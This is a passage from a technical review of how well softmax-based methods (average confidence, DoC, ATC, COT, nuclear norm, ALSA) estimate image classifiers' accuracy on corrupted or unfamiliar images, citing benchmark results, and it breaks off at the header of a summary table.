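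The experiments covered eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 with its corrupted version. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple model to tell its images from the training images. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant solution. This pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and across several training objectives.

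Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and training tunes those weights to patterns in the training images. Unfamiliar images produce patterns that match the weights less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, leaving the constants that each layer adds regardless of the image. The researchers calculated what a network would output from these constants alone and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution. They saw the same shrinking in a larger ImageNet network given sketches and artistic renditions, and in networks with and without normalization layers.

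Results from CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, show the same pattern. *Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) measured the entropy of CLIP's outputs without any adaptation. On clean ImageNet, accuracy was 67.0% and average entropy was 0.75. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, accuracy was 23.1% and entropy was 2.40. CLIP became less certain as it became less accurate, but its output was still far from uniform, since equal probabilities for all 1,000 classes would give an entropy of 6.91.

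Outputs do not always drift toward the constant solution. Digits altered to fool the network moved its outputs away from that solution. Impulse noise did the same in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, although Gaussian blur moved that network's outputs toward the constant solution, as expected. As the impulse noise increased, the signals inside the network grew and the estimated ages rose. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

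AC can also misestimate accuracy when a network's outputs drift towards caution. In the two-class example, halving the class means lowers AC from 0.841 to 0.796, but accuracy falls to 0.691. The quality of the estimate depends on whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy, which Kang and colleagues did not measure. AC and accuracy match again at the end of the drift. A ten-class network that outputs about 10% for every class has an AC of about 0.10, and its accuracy on balanced data is also about 0.10. Before that point, AC could be too high, too low or correct.

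### When the two accounts conflict

The claims that confidence grows on unfamiliar inputs and that outputs drift towards a constant mostly concern different kinds of input. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) points out that "far from the training data" can mean an ordinary input multiplied by a large number, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, or an unfamiliar picture whose pixels stay within the normal range. Kang and colleagues study the second case, and their theory limits the size of the input. The same network can therefore satisfy the theorem and still become less confident on most unfamiliar photographs.

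The accounts conflict when a corruption makes images unfamiliar but also strengthens the signals inside the network, because the differences between an image's logits cannot both grow and shrink. For example, impulse noise strengthened the signals in the age estimator, although the images' unfamiliarity would have suggested weaker ones.

Pearce and colleagues show that each logit in the last layer depends on the length of the image's feature vector and on how well the vector's direction matches the class. Length acts like an inverse temperature. Logits of 3, 1 and 0, for example, give a softmax confidence of 0.844. Halving the vector's length halves the logits, ignoring bias terms, and lowers the confidence to 0.629. Doubling it raises the confidence to 0.980. The predicted class stays the same each time. A corruption can therefore change confidence considerably through length alone, without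 changing accuracy, as in the last row of the table.

Pearce and colleagues found that networks trained on standard image datasets tended to give pictures from other datasets feature vectors that were shorter and matched every class less well. Both changes usually lower confidence. When confidence stayed high, the main cause was overlap between the features of unfamiliar pictures and those of the training images. Extrapolation far from any training features mattered less.

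Overlap also causes the problem in the two-class example, where a noisy image with $x=2$ is indistinguishable from a clean one with the same value. Pearce and colleagues provide only indirect evidence for this, because they tested whether low confidence reveals that an image comes from a different dataset from the training data. A digit classifier shown a photograph of a shoe has no correct answer, so there is no accuracy to compare with its confidence. Still, their result suggests that overconfidence on corrupted images doesn't require the limit in the ReLU theorem.

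### Collapse onto a few classes

Corruption also changes which classes a network predicts. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell to 41.6% under Gaussian noise. It still did very well on one class (frogs, assuming the dataset's usual class order) because it labelled many other images as frogs too. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), predictions on pixelated and noisy CIFAR-10 images became more concentrated on a few classes as severity rose, and the type of corruption determined which classes those were.

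One likely cause is that a corruption moves the features of all images in a similar direction. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) compared the final features of 50,000 ImageNet images with those of the same images under heavy Gaussian noise. The cosine similarity between each image's clean and noisy features (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) averaged −0.44. Subtracting the average shift from the noisy features raised it to 0.51. Because logits are linear in the final features, a shift common to all images changes a given class's logit by the same amount in every image, and so favours some classes regardless of what the image shows.

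We can add such a shift to the two-class example by keeping the noise at 1 and adding 1 to every $x$, which moves the class means to 2 and 0. The classifier now gets 97.7% of the first class right but only 50% of the second, for an accuracy of 0.739. It predicts the first class for 73.9% of images, although only half belong to it. AC is 0.859, which is 12 points above the accuracy.

Pseudo-label shift is the difference between the mix of predicted classes and the mix of true classes. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) explains how AC misses this shift, using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to radar.

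Suppose one has to pair each output of the classifier with a label, and that pairing an output with class $k$ costs $1-p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gave to that class. The cheapest label for any image is then the class that the classifier predicted, at a cost of one minus its confidence. Averaged over all images, this comes to

$$1-\mathrm{AC}$$

which is the error rate that AC implies. AC therefore measures how far the outputs are from the classifier's own predictions. Any other set of labels, including the true one, would cost at least as much. A classifier that confidently labels everything "frog" is very close to its own predictions, and AC gives it a high score.

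Pseudo-label shift can be measured with the same kind of cost. Changing a label from one class to another costs 1, so if $q_k$ is the share of images predicted as class $k$ and $\pi_k$ the true share, the cheapest way to turn one mix into the other costs

$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left|q_k-\pi_k\right|$$

A network's error rate is at least the smallest share of its predictions that would have to change for the predicted class proportions to match the true ones, because correcting every mistake would also make them match. If a network labels half of a balanced ten-class test set as frogs, at least 40% of its predictions are wrong, however confident it is.

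In the shifted example, $d$ is 0.239 and the true error rate is 0.261, but AC implies an error rate of 0.141. Anyone who knew that the classes were equally common could tell that AC was too high without labelling any images. Estimators that compare outputs with known class proportions use this idea.

Experiments confirm that the two errors tend to occur together. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, Lu and colleagues found that AC's error rose strongly with pseudo-label shift. Zang and colleagues found the same with networks that detect ships and buoys in radar echoes from the sea surface. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording made under a particular sea state, and tested each on 70 recordings made at other times. AC often underestimated the error rate by a wide margin, and its estimates were worst where the detectors made the most errors. These results support the general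 argument, but because they come from radar data with one simulated target class added, they give little indication of how large AC's error would be on photographs.

Neglect of pseudo-label shift is not a general explanation for AC's optimism, although Zang and colleagues call it the fundamental reason. When noise triples in the two-class example, the classifier still predicts each class half the time, so there is no pseudo-label shift, yet AC is 28 points too high. Predictions can also collapse onto one class without overconfidence. If a ten-class network drifts to almost equal probabilities with "frog" slightly ahead, it labels every picture a frog, but its AC and its accuracy on balanced data are both about 0.10. Some correlation between pseudo-label shift and AC's optimism is still expected, because a large shift can occur only where the true error is large, which is also where an optimistic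 estimate can be furthest from the truth. Lu and colleagues more cautiously describe the link between pseudo-label shift and miscalibration as empirical.

Using the bound also requires knowing the true class proportions. Over a large test set, they may be close to those in the training data, as both papers assume. In a batch of 64 images drawn at random from ten equally common classes, chance alone makes the true proportions differ from an even split by about 15 points on this measure. The setting can also skew the proportions, since a camera pointed at a pond may capture mostly frogs.

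## How the error varies with severity and corruption type

Researchers measure the gap between confidence and accuracy by running a fixed network on each corrupted copy of a labelled test set. Most older networks became more overconfident as severity rose. Some newer ones did so more slowly. Other newer ones started out underconfident, so corruption at first brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. The gap also varies with the type of corruption, and noise has produced some of the largest gaps.

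### Growth with severity

An early large comparison came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 corrupted test sets, covering 16 types of corruption at five severities. On both datasets, accuracy fell and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity. The ECE also varied widely between sets:

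| Classifier | ECE, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, one network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Average confidence (AC) cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so for the single CIFAR-10 network it was within 12.7 points of accuracy on half the sets. On the worst quarter, the ECE was at least 0.288, so the error could be 28.8 points or more. These quartiles pool all severities, so they show how large the error can get but not how it grows with severity. Ovadia and colleagues also plot results separately for each severity, and those plots show the growth.

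An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, here ten copies trained from different random starting points. Averaging lowers confidence when the copies disagree. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "dog" 0.9, their average has a confidence of only about 0.5. An ensemble's AC can therefore never exceed the mean AC of its members. The ensembles were also more accurate on corrupted images, which further narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Size does not explain the benefit, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated at medium and high severities.

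After Ovadia and colleagues calibrated the networks' confidences on clean validation images, the expected calibration error (ECE) was low at low severities but rose considerably as the corruption got stronger.

### Newer architectures

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models from 16 families, including vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which, unlike residual networks, do not use convolutions. On ImageNet-C, ECE generally rose with severity, but more slowly for transformers and Mixers than for the other families. Larger models also stayed better calibrated than smaller ones of the same family. In the three best families, ECE changed much less than the error rate, and Minderer and colleagues suggest that for some recent models the loss of accuracy is probably the more serious problem in practice.

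Small increases in ECE should be interpreted cautiously, because part of the measured value is due to chance. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 images from each corrupted set into 100 equal bins of 400. Chance alone moves a bin's measured accuracy by about 0.02 on average when half the predictions are right, and by about 0.009 when 95% are right. Even a perfectly calibrated network would therefore show a slightly higher ECE as its accuracy fell towards 50%. This effect is far too small to explain the upper-quartile ECEs reported by Ovadia and colleagues, but it could account for a rise of about 0.01.

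It is unclear what makes the newer models more robust. Pretraining on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million barely changed the ECE of one family of residual networks on clean images, and Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more. Later results make architecture alone an unlikely explanation. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained five architectures from scratch on each of four datasets of full-size photographs. The vision transformer had the highest ECE on ordinary test images from all four datasets. On a dataset of man-made objects, its ECE reached 0.21, compared with 0.04 for a 50-layer residual network. Even Jaeger and colleagues' pretrained transformer lost almost as much calibration on corrupted CIFAR-100 images as their small convolutional network did.

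### Underconfident models

In the 2021 comparison, one family, EfficientNets trained with label smoothing, had a lower ECE at higher severities. Label smoothing lowers confidence, and these networks were underconfident on clean images. Corruption pushed them towards overconfidence, as it did other networks, and this partly offset their underconfidence.

An invented example shows what this does to the estimates. Suppose an underconfident classifier has the following results:

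| Images | Accuracy | AC | Error of AC, in points | Error of DoC, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.75 | −10 | 0 |
| Moderately corrupted | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | +10 |
| Severely corrupted | 0.40 | 0.50 | +10 | +20 |

As the confidence gap rises steadily from −10 to +10, the error of AC shrinks to zero and then grows again. Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for the underconfidence seen on clean images, which is no longer there once the images are corrupted, so its error grows from the start. ECE can therefore fall while the model moves steadily towards overconfidence, and finding the severity at which AC is right requires labels.

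Minderer and colleagues found the same shift in the EfficientNets. When they corrected each model's initial underconfidence or overconfidence with a temperature fitted on clean images, ECE rose with severity in every model family. They also trained networks with different amounts of label smoothing. The amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on corruption severity before temperature scaling, but after scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

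*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the newest models at the time were typically underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, and that their ECE fell as ImageNet-C severity rose. At high severity they were close to calibrated or slightly overconfident, whereas older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. This is partly because the newer models started out underconfident, but they also moved less far towards overconfidence, so DoC should also have a smaller error on them.

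For models that answer questions about images, accuracy does not always fall as corruption becomes more severe. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 such models on multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because some wrong answers became right, while the probabilities given to the options became a worse guide to correctness. Sui and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which corruption changes the models' predictions, so their results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

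### Differences between corruption types

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports the largest gap measured for a whole family of corruptions. It tested 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. On the noise types (Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse), mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 points on average, so average accuracy was at most 62%. On clean images, a comparable network from the study had 96.3% confidence and 92.1% accuracy, a gap of about 4 points.

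The study mainly tested whether a prediction that stays the same after small changes to the image is more likely to be correct. For noisy images, checking whether a slight blur changed the prediction ranked correct predictions above wrong ones 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the difference between the two largest logits. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes was probably based on that noise. This fits the two-class example, in which the classifier mistakes noise for evidence.

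A score combining all six small changes beat the logit difference by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC on the noise types, but was about 0.04 worse on blur and no better, or slightly worse, on most weather and digital corruptions. Across the 19 types, the changes added more information where the network was more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88). That result comes from a scoring rule fitted on labelled examples of the same corruption. Without such labels, most of the benefit on noise disappeared.

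Strong corruption can also lower accuracy by about the same amount on two sets of images while affecting confidence very differently. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) provides indirect evidence for this on ImageNet-C. The method gives each image every label whose score passes a threshold fitted on clean images, so an image gets no label if no score passes.

| Corruption at severity 5 | Images with the true label in their set | Images with no label |
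|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 5% | 76% |
| Defocus blur | 23% | 50% |
| Elastic distortion | 26% | 16% |
| Fog | 36% | 26% |
| Brightness | 75% | 10% |

Defocus blur and elastic distortion did similar damage by the first measure, but three times as many blurred images as distorted ones got no label. Most distorted images still got at least one label, but about two thirds of those did not get the true one. A low score under blur would at least have alerted the owner, but there was much less warning under elastic distortion.

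The severity level predicts neither effect well. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a strong reduction in brightness lowered the accuracy of nine vision-language models by 1.6 points on average, while weak glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Any curve of error against severity that averages over corruption types therefore mixes images with very different amounts of damage.

Results for medical and satellite images vary just as much. *CRS-Bench* (2026) measured how much corruption raised the ECE of medical image classifiers. For one model on photographs of the retina, the average rise was 0.128 and the worst was 0.418. On a set of chest X-rays, no model's ECE rose by more than 0.038. Loss of calibration correlated only moderately (0.63) with loss of ability to tell the classes apart, so one is not a reliable sign of the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 networks for satellite images. Under the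 heaviest cloud, their average accuracy was 15%, yet they remained overconfident. A filter meant to hold back doubtful predictions let nearly all of them through.

Many of these figures are averages over severities, including the 38 points on noise and the average rise on retinal photographs. The errors that Garg and colleagues report for AC are also averages, over many test sets. These averages show that the error is large but not that it grows with severity, because a constant error would give the same average. The evidence that it grows comes from studies that report severities separately, which are those of Ovadia and colleagues and Minderer and colleagues, and the results for older networks in *Beyond Overconfidence*. The underconfident models are the exception, because their error shrank at first.

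### Confidence lost for the same loss of accuracy

Corruption usually lowers confidence, and Su and colleagues measured by how much. They compared corruption with a less visible kind of shift, in which a network learns a broad category from some of its subtypes and is then tested on others. For example, a network might learn to recognize an order of animals from half of its species and be tested on the rest. The images are sharp and the broad category still applies, but the species are new.

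A fair comparison requires both shifts to reduce accuracy by the same amount. Su and colleagues applied the 15 standard corruptions to test images of familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the strength that lowered accuracy as much as the unfamiliar subtypes did. They left out corruptions that were too weak or too strong at every severity to match that drop, and averaged the loss of confidence over the rest. All the models in this test were 50-layer residual networks trained from scratch.

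| Dataset | Accuracy lost (approx.) | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to new subtypes | Corruptions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 14 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Man-made objects, 26 categories | 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 11 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 3 |

On average, accuracy fell by about 28 points under both corruption and new subtypes, while confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 under new subtypes. Confidence therefore responded to visible damage, but under corruption it fell by only about 0.6 points for each point of accuracy lost. The confidence gap grew by roughly 11 points under corruption and 19 under new subtypes, which are also the approximate errors DoC would make.

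The ratio is about 0.6 on all four datasets, but it may not support a simple correction because it is an average over corruption types, at one chosen loss of accuracy per dataset and for a single architecture. Under noise on CIFAR-10, the gap reached 38 points, compared with 4 points for the comparable clean network. At a ratio of 0.6, accuracy would have had to fall by more than 80 points to produce that increase.

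### High correlation with a large error

Several studies judge an estimator by how closely it follows accuracy across many corrupted sets, and AC often does well on this test. Deng and colleagues plotted AC against accuracy for each set, after rescaling both to spread out values near 0 and 1, and fitted a straight line. On ImageNet-C, the line's $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that it explains, was 0.970 for a vision transformer, 0.963 for a DenseNet, and 0.930 and 0.964 for two versions of CLIP. It was only 0.543 for a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

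A high $R^2$ does not mean that AC is close to the accuracy, because the fitted line can have any slope and any starting level. Suppose accuracy on four sets is 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and AC is 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. All four points lie on the line

$$\mathrm{AC}=0.45+0.5\times\text{accuracy}$$

so without any rescaling $R^2$ is exactly 1. Yet AC is too high by 5, 15, 25 and 35 points, an average error of 20. An owner who knew the line could recover the accuracy from AC exactly, but fitting it takes labelled corrupted images.

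DoC is AC minus a constant, so the two give very different estimates for a network with a large clean gap. But Deng and colleagues report the same $R^2$ for both on ImageNet-C to three decimals, with 0.970 for the vision transformer and 0.543 for the ConvNeXt.

On CIFAR-10, similar networks showed both good correlation and a large error. Deng and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.924 for a ResNet-20, 0.932 for a VGG-11 and 0.817 for a RepVGG-A0. Versions of all three architectures were among the 14 networks whose confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 38 points under noise.

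The low $R^2$ for the ConvNeXt may come from mixing corruption types. If the results for noise and blur follow different lines, no single line will fit both. The same network had an $R^2$ of 0.969 on ImageNet-3D, which has six corruptions, including fog, flash and several kinds of blur, but no noise. Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Correlation across test sets is also weak evidence that AC can compare models. Deng and colleagues ranked 65 CIFAR-10 networks by their AC on images with Gaussian noise at severity 5. The rank correlation with the networks' true accuracy was 0.05, so choosing the most confident network would have been little better than picking one at random. The correlation was 0.82 for a different pool of models on blurred ImageNet images.

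## Corrections that use the softmax outputs

Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate accuracy better from softmax outputs. Some remove overconfidence that a network already had on clean images, some treat each class separately, and some detect when predictions collapse onto a few classes. All can miss corruption that makes a network more confident while its predictions stay spread across the classes.

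### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax. Its user chooses $T$ on labelled clean images, usually by making the true labels as probable as possible. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, instead choose the $T$ that makes average confidence (AC) equal the clean accuracy:

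$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_i}{T}\right)_{j}=A_{\text{clean}}$$

where $z_i$ holds the logits of image $i$. Difference of confidences (DoC) also removes the clean gap, by subtracting it, but the two corrections respond differently to corruption. Take an overconfident two-class network whose logits differ by 8 on clean images and by 4 on corrupted ones. Its confidence falls from 0.9997 to 0.982, so DoC lowers its estimate by less than 2 points. With a temperature of 4, the differences are 2 and 1, and confidence falls from 0.881 to 0.731, or 15 points. Scaling moves the confidences away from 1, where large changes in the logits hardly show.

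This may explain a result from Li and colleagues, who tested very overconfident networks on 95 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 32.6 points for AC, 11.7 for DoC and 6.5 for AC after temperature scaling.

A temperature chosen on clean images stays fixed as the images get worse, but in the earlier two-class example the right temperature rises with the noise. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, calibration error still grew with corruption severity after calibration on clean images.

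Other versions adjust the temperature to the shift, which they must infer without labels. In the two-class example, doubling the noise raises the variance of the feature $x$ from 2 to 5. If the corruption is known to have only added noise, $T$ should be 4, but assuming that it stretched the whole feature gives a $T$ of about 1.6 from the same variance. Li and colleagues mention methods that use unlabelled images from the new setting or labelled images from several settings, but note that these typically require retraining or data that an owner may not have.

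Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts the images above a confidence threshold, depends on how the images rank by confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling preserves that ranking, so it doesn't affect ATC. With more classes, it can reorder the images because the lower logits also affect the softmax confidence. In tests by Li and colleagues, applying temperature scaling before ATC cut its error on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 4.2 to 2.7 points but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 4.1 to 5.0. With or without scaling, ATC overestimates accuracy when noise pushes too many wrong predictions above the threshold.

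### Separate corrections for each class

A single correction can miss opposite errors in different classes. Suppose a network is 20 points overconfident when it predicts "cat" and 10 points underconfident when it predicts "dog". If a third of its clean predictions are "cat" and the rest are "dog", the errors cancel, so the clean gap is zero and DoC subtracts nothing. In a later batch where two thirds of the predictions are "cat", AC is 10 points too high.

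Class-specific scores avoid this by grouping the labelled clean images by predicted class and fitting a separate temperature, difference or threshold for each group. Each new image gets the correction for its predicted class. In the example, class-specific DoC would subtract 20 points from the confidence of each "cat" prediction and add 10 to that of each "dog" prediction, which is exactly right as long as the two gaps haven't changed.

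Confidence errors often differ between classes when some classes are rare in training. Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with 100 times as many images of the most common class as of the rarest, and the networks became overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Class-specific thresholds lowered ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points across the two CIFAR datasets, a set of skin-lesion photographs and four kinds of confidence score. With temperature scaling added, the error fell from 4.45 to 2.93. Class-specific temperatures without thresholds helped much less, and for softmax confidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 they raised the error from 6.5 to 7.1.

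Each class also needs enough labelled images, about 60 by Li and colleagues' recommendation. A more basic problem is that the correction depends on the predicted class. If noise makes a network label trucks as frogs, the trucks get the frog correction, which comes from clean images that the network labelled as frogs. When the test set contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, class-specific scores lowered the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful.

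### Confidence optimal transport

Confidence optimal transport (COT), introduced by Lu and colleagues, uses the known class proportions to detect a collapse onto a few classes. As in the earlier argument about pseudo-label shift, pairing an output with class $k$ costs $1-p_k$. AC lets every output take its cheapest label. COT hands out a fixed supply of labels, in the proportions of the clean data, and finds the cheapest way to do so. If $y_i$ is the label given to image $i$ and $\pi_k$ the known share of class $k$, the estimated error is

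$$\hat{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{COT}}=\min_{y}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-p_{i,y_i}\right),\quad\text{where each class } k \text{ occurs } n\pi_k \text{ times.}$$

Suppose a network gives four pictures cat probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. It labels all four "cat", and AC is 0.81. If half the pictures show dogs, COT has to assign two dog labels, and it assigns them to the last two pictures because this minimizes the total distance between the probabilities and the labels. The distances are then 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.39, so the estimated accuracy is 0.61, compared with a true accuracy of 0.50.

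COT also works well in the two-class example when 1 is added to every feature value. It estimates accuracy at 0.755, while AC estimates 0.859 and the true accuracy is 0.739. It doesn't help when noise triples, because the most probable labels already have the right proportions, so COT equals AC.

Lu and colleagues prove that COT never predicts a smaller error than AC does. They consider this an advantage because AC underestimates error much more often than it overestimates it. If the class mix is the same as in the clean data, COT's predicted error is also at least half the pseudo-label shift. This guarantee is weak because the true error is at least the full shift, as the four pictures show. A variant called COTT applies a threshold to the transport costs instead of averaging them.

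The time needed to find the optimal assignment grows with the cube of the number of images. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), which describes the first version of the method, therefore splits large test sets into batches of 2,000. The paper also acknowledges that COT rested mostly on heuristics and empirical observation.

### The 2024 comparison on a ResNet-50

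*The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) compared the four estimates for a fixed ResNet-50 on 23 ImageNet-style datasets, some of which contain many separate test sets. The table gives the MAE in percentage points for some of these datasets.

| Test images | AC | DoC | ATC | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 10.06 | 6.61 | 7.44 | 2.23 |
| Continually Changing Corruptions | 15.51 | 11.95 | 6.05 | 2.04 |
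| Sketches | 22.34 | 18.78 | 0.15 | 4.23 |
| Photographs from ImageNet-D | 10.56 | 7.00 | 1.35 | 27.54 |
| Deliberately obfuscated images | 99.90 | 96.34 | 99.90 | 0.12 |
| Average of all 23 datasets | 26.02 | 22.29 | 11.81 | 8.17 |

DoC's error was almost exactly 3.56 points below AC's on most of the datasets. DoC subtracts the same clean gap on every dataset, so it removed about a third of AC's error on ImageNet-C, where that error was moderate, and a very small share of it on the hardest sets.

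The obfuscated images were altered on purpose to mislead a classifier. Errors of 99.90 for both AC and ATC mean that the network was almost completely confident about every image and wrong about nearly all of them. Since every image was above the threshold, ATC estimated an accuracy of about 100%. COT was off by only 0.12 points. We would expect this if the network put nearly all the images into very few classes, because COT would then have to give most of them a different label and count each of those as nearly a full error.

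COT's lead over ATC in the overall average also depends on this one dataset. Without the obfuscated images, ATC's average error is 7.8 points and COT's is 8.5. ATC was more accurate than COT on 13 of the 23 datasets. The result is clearer for synthetic corruption, where COT had the lowest error of the four methods on all four benchmarks, between 2.0 and 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 to 12.2 for ATC. The paper's own method, which counts predictions that change during adaptation, had a lower average error than COT over all 23 datasets, at 5.75 points.

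COT's advantage did not hold on a newer architecture. Press and colleagues found that COT's error on ImageNet-C was 22.24 points with a vision transformer, ten times its error with the ResNet-50. They do not explain the difference, but underconfidence is a plausible cause, because if AC already underestimates a network's accuracy, COT can only match that estimate or make it worse.

### The nuclear norm and SoftmaxCorr

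The nuclear norm detects collapse without any stated class proportions. One stacks the softmax outputs of $n$ images into a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per class. The nuclear norm $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows extend in each independent direction. The sum is large if the rows are confident and point towards many different classes. Deng and colleagues scale it as follows for $K$ classes:

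$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,K)\,n}}$$

*What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SoftmaxCorr, which uses the same matrix $P$ to compute $C=P^\top P/n$. The entry of $C$ for two classes is large if the network often gives both of them probability on the same image. If the network is confident, $C$ is nearly zero off the diagonal, and if it also predicts the classes in the right proportions, the diagonal matches those proportions. SoftmaxCorr is the cosine similarity between $C$ and an ideal matrix with the true class proportions on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Tu and colleagues estimate these proportions by averaging a large vision-language model's predictions on the test images.

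Two cats and two dogs are enough to show how the scores behave:

| Network's outputs | AC | Nuclear norm | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain "cat", two certain "dog" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four certain "cat" | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Equal probabilities on all four | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Both scores fall when the network labels everything "cat", while AC stays at 1. But a network that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat scores 1.00 on all three measures, despite being wrong every time. The nuclear norm also rises with the noise in the two-class example, because the outputs become more confident and remain evenly divided between the classes.

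On real corruption benchmarks, the nuclear norm follows accuracy closely. Deng and colleagues report an average $R^2$ of 0.981 on ImageNet-C, compared with 0.979 for COT, 0.876 for AC and 0.859 for ATC. The biggest improvement was on the ConvNeXt, where the nuclear norm had an $R^2$ of 0.967 and AC had 0.543. ATC had the highest average on the 3D corruptions, at 0.985 compared with 0.975 for the nuclear norm, so counting classes doesn't always help.

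Converting the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate requires a line fitted on labelled corrupted images, which AC, DoC, ATC and COT don't need. The line may not hold for corruptions unlike those used to fit it.

SoftmaxCorr is instead meant to rank several networks on one test set. Its average $R^2$ on ImageNet-C was 0.862, lower than AC's, but it ranked networks much better than AC under heavy noise. On the 65 CIFAR-10 networks for which AC's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.05, Deng and colleagues found correlations of 0.931 for SoftmaxCorr, 0.939 for the nuclear norm and 0.955 for COT.

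### Anchors among the logits

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, estimate from the logits themselves how likely each prediction is to be correct. Their method places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of labelled clean images. Anchor $j$ has a position $a_j$, a strength $s_j$ and a rate of decay $v_j$. A positive strength marks a region where predictions tend to be right, and a negative one a region where they tend to be wrong. For an image with logits $z$, the estimated probability of a correct prediction is

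$$\sigma\!\left(\sum_{j}s_j\,e^{-v_j^2\,\mathrm{dist}(z,a_j)^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and dist is one minus the cosine similarity. Training adjusts all the anchors to predict which clean images the network gets right, and stops when the average probability matches the clean accuracy. An image too far from every anchor gets a probability of $1/K$, as if the network had guessed. The accuracy estimate is the average over all images.

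Anchors can capture differences between classes, because classes occupy different regions. Liu and colleagues also argue that the softmax discards useful information about the size of the logits. However, cosine similarity ignores the length of a logit vector, so doubling all of an image's logits doesn't change its estimate. In the two-class example the logits are $x$ and $-x$, so the logit vector can point in only two directions, and ALSA would estimate an accuracy of 0.841 at every noise level. When noise triples, that is closer to the truth than AC's 0.915, but ALSA would not detect any of the decline in accuracy.

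ALSA assumes that a prediction with a given logit vector is as likely to be correct on new images as on clean ones. Liu and colleagues report that this assumption becomes less valid under extreme corruption, where ALSA tends to overestimate accuracy. They write that ALSA outperformed the other methods in this experiment, but ATC and COT have lower average errors in their table. On CIFAR-10-C the errors were 2.28 points for ATC, 3.18 for COT and 4.18 for ALSA, and on CIFAR-100-C they were 3.85, 2.41 and 6.56. ALSA did better on other shifts. For digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds, its error was 3.09 points, compared with 4.96 for COT and more than 13 for AC, DoC and ATC.

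### Why the rankings differ between papers

The table brings together the errors on corrupted images, in percentage points. A dash means that the paper does not report that combination.

| Study and test | AC | AC, temperature-scaled | DoC | ATC | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
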